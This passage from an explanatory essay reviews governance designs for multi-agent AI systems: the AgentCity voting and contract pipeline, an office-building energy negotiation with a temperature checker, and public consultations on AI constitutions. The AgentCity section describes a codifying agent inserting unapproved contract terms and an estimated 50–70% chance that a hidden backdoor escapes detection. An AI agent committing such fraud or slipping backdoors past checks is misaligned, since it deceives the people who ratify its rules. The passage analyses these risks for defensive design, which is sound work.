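The example also shows that a plan can pass every check and still be flawed. Classification is meant to be reliable because at least two of three separate runs must give the same answer. But the second producer won two of the three runs, so its two answers alone are enough for a majority. The regulatory agent's test for monopolies doesn't catch this because it measures each producer's share of the whole mission. With only two producers, that test would let one take about 80% of the work.

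The main part of the paper describes a more democratic process. Any producer can propose a plan if at least five agents sponsor it. The agents take a preliminary vote, discuss the proposals for up to three rounds and then rank them all, with one vote per agent. At least 60% of the agents must take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. If there is a tie, as when the housemates' rankings formed a cycle, the proposal whose worst defeat was the smallest wins. The housemates' three options had equally bad worst defeats, so they would still need another way to choose. A program then checks the winner against the foundational rules, and a codifying agent fills in a standard contract.

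That last agent could commit much the same kind of fraud as a legislator agent, by writing something into the contract that nobody had approved. Ruan and Zhang require it to use separately registered software. They also add automatic checks and, for risky missions, a human review. They estimate that if an attacker controlled both the agent and that software, a well-hidden backdoor would still get through 50% to 70% of the time, which they call unacceptably high for critical infrastructure. The design also has no structural protection against an attacker who controls both signing agents.

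### A planned test of AgentCity

When Ruan and Zhang published the paper, they had run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. In the planned main experiment, 200 agents will share a limited pool of resources for 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no rules to the full system, with ten runs of each. Ruan and Zhang have announced their hypotheses in advance, along with the results that would count against those hypotheses, which will make it harder to explain away a failure.

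The "endogenous compliance premium" is meant to measure the extra compliance that agents show because they made a rule themselves. But the experiment calculates it by comparing compliance with rules enforced by contracts to compliance with rules written into the agents' instructions. Agents may comply more with the contracts because contracts are harder to break. To isolate the effect of choosing the rule, the researchers would need a random override like the one Dal Bó and colleagues used.

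The experiment is also meant to test the broader claim that a group of agents will behave as people want if each agent is aligned with its owner and each owner is accountable. Aligning each agent with its owner isn't enough by itself, because two agents that serve their owners perfectly will both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, leaving both owners worse off. The claim therefore depends on the sanctions, which take money from owners whose agents misbehave. It also depends on most owners being reasonable, as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that aligning agents individually doesn't guarantee that a population of them will be aligned.

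### A hot afternoon in an office building

A contract can stop a payment, but some harm is physical and happens before anyone can be fined. Ghoroghi describes an imaginary office building where separate agents represent the electricity grid, the building's operator and the tenants, and a fourth tracks carbon emissions. At 13:20 on a summer day, the grid's agent offers to pay the building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00, and the building has 60 seconds to commit.

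The operator earns more for a larger reduction, so its agent proposes to cut 150 kilowatts by cooling the building less, which would leave the tenants hotter. Their lease allows temperatures of 21 to 26 degrees, but their agent may raise the upper limit to 27 for an event that comes with compensation, and it agrees to do so. A rule that overrides the lease limits occupied rooms to 28 degrees, and none of the agents can waive it.

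Before any command reaches the cooling system, a separate program uses a model of the building to predict the resulting temperature. In the example, the prediction has a margin of error of 1.2 degrees. The program checks the central prediction against the lease, since the parties to the lease can agree on how to share the risk. It adds the full margin when checking against the absolute ceiling, because that rule protects people who aren't part of the bargain.

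| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in power | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Method | Raise the cooling water's temperature by 3 degrees | Cool the building early, then raise it by 2 degrees |
| Predicted peak (limit: 27 degrees) | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| Peak with margin of error (limit: 28 degrees) | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Result | Refused | Accepted |

The program rejects the first plan and lists the limits it would break. The operator's agent revises the plan in under 30 seconds, and the building is committed 47 seconds after the request. The grid's request is met in full, the operator earns less than it had hoped, and the offices stay below the ceiling if the model is correct.

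Negotiation alone might not have protected everyone in the building. An agent for the tenants might accept 29 degrees in return for enough money, even though someone working there has a heart condition. Ghoroghi proposes that a rule should be hard for the parties present to change if the worst harm they could do to others by changing it is greater than the worst harm from being stuck with it. Changing the 28-degree ceiling would require notice, the consent of every class of party and approval by a person, whereas the tenants' agent can relax the lease limit by a degree on its own.

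Someone still has to choose the 28-degree ceiling, which Ghoroghi calls a political choice and not a physical constant. The prediction's safety margin is also a political choice. With a margin of 1.4 degrees instead of 1.2, the program would have rejected the revised plan too, so whoever sets the margin influences which bargains are possible.

It is easier to detect when the program wrongly allows a plan than when it wrongly refuses one, because thermometers will show that the rooms got too hot, but nobody can measure what a refused plan would have done. An operator that loses money through needless refusals would have to appeal to human auditors, who could rerun the refused plan on a more detailed model using that day's actual weather. The example is an illustration, not a trial, so it doesn't show how often such appeals would succeed or whether a real building's model could be accurate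 enough.

### Asking the public

The people affected by a developer's rules could help write them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI system should follow. They chose participants to resemble the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements through an online tool called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

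Polis groups people who vote alike, and in this case it found two groups. The researchers favoured statements with support in both, scoring each one by multiplying its rates of agreement in the two groups. A statement scores 0.36 if 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree with it, and 0.42 if 65% of each group agree. The method therefore favours a compromise over a principle that one side loves and the other dislikes, much as Nash's product rule favours a deal in which both parties gain. It also tends to leave out questions that deeply divide people, such as whether an AI system should put the common good before individual liberty, even though the model still has to deal with them.

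The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, and the two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The case for asking the public doesn't depend on the bias result, because people could reasonably want a say even if their rules made no measurable difference.

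Anthropic kept control throughout. The researchers supplied the first statements, removed some later ones, combined duplicates and reworded the results for training. The public's constitution didn't replace the one Anthropic used for its products. The company later added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, crediting the project.

In its collective alignment work, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to rank several possible answers to the same questions and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those that a model produced by applying the Model Spec, a set of rules OpenAI had already written. The two sets of rankings largely agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the Model Spec and adopted only some of them.

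The two methods give people different kinds of influence. Participants in the Anthropic project could raise subjects the company had not thought of, though many of their statements were vague. OpenAI's participants judged specific answers, which is easier to do well, but OpenAI chose the questions and had to infer the principles behind the rankings. OpenAI also used a model to apply the Model Spec, so some apparent disagreements could have come from how the model applied it rather than from the document itself.

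Both projects consulted people but didn't let them vote on the final text, so participants couldn't reject it as agents in the social delegation cycle can. They supplied wishes, and the company merged them and decided what to adopt. Ratification would require more, such as a commitment by the company to adopt any principle that passes an agreed threshold or to publish a reason for each one it rejects. The company would also have to decide who votes, since 1,000 Americans can't consent on behalf of a model's users in other countries. Even so, both projects consulted people who would have to live with the results, whereas most of the AI constitutional assemblies left humans out of their drafts.
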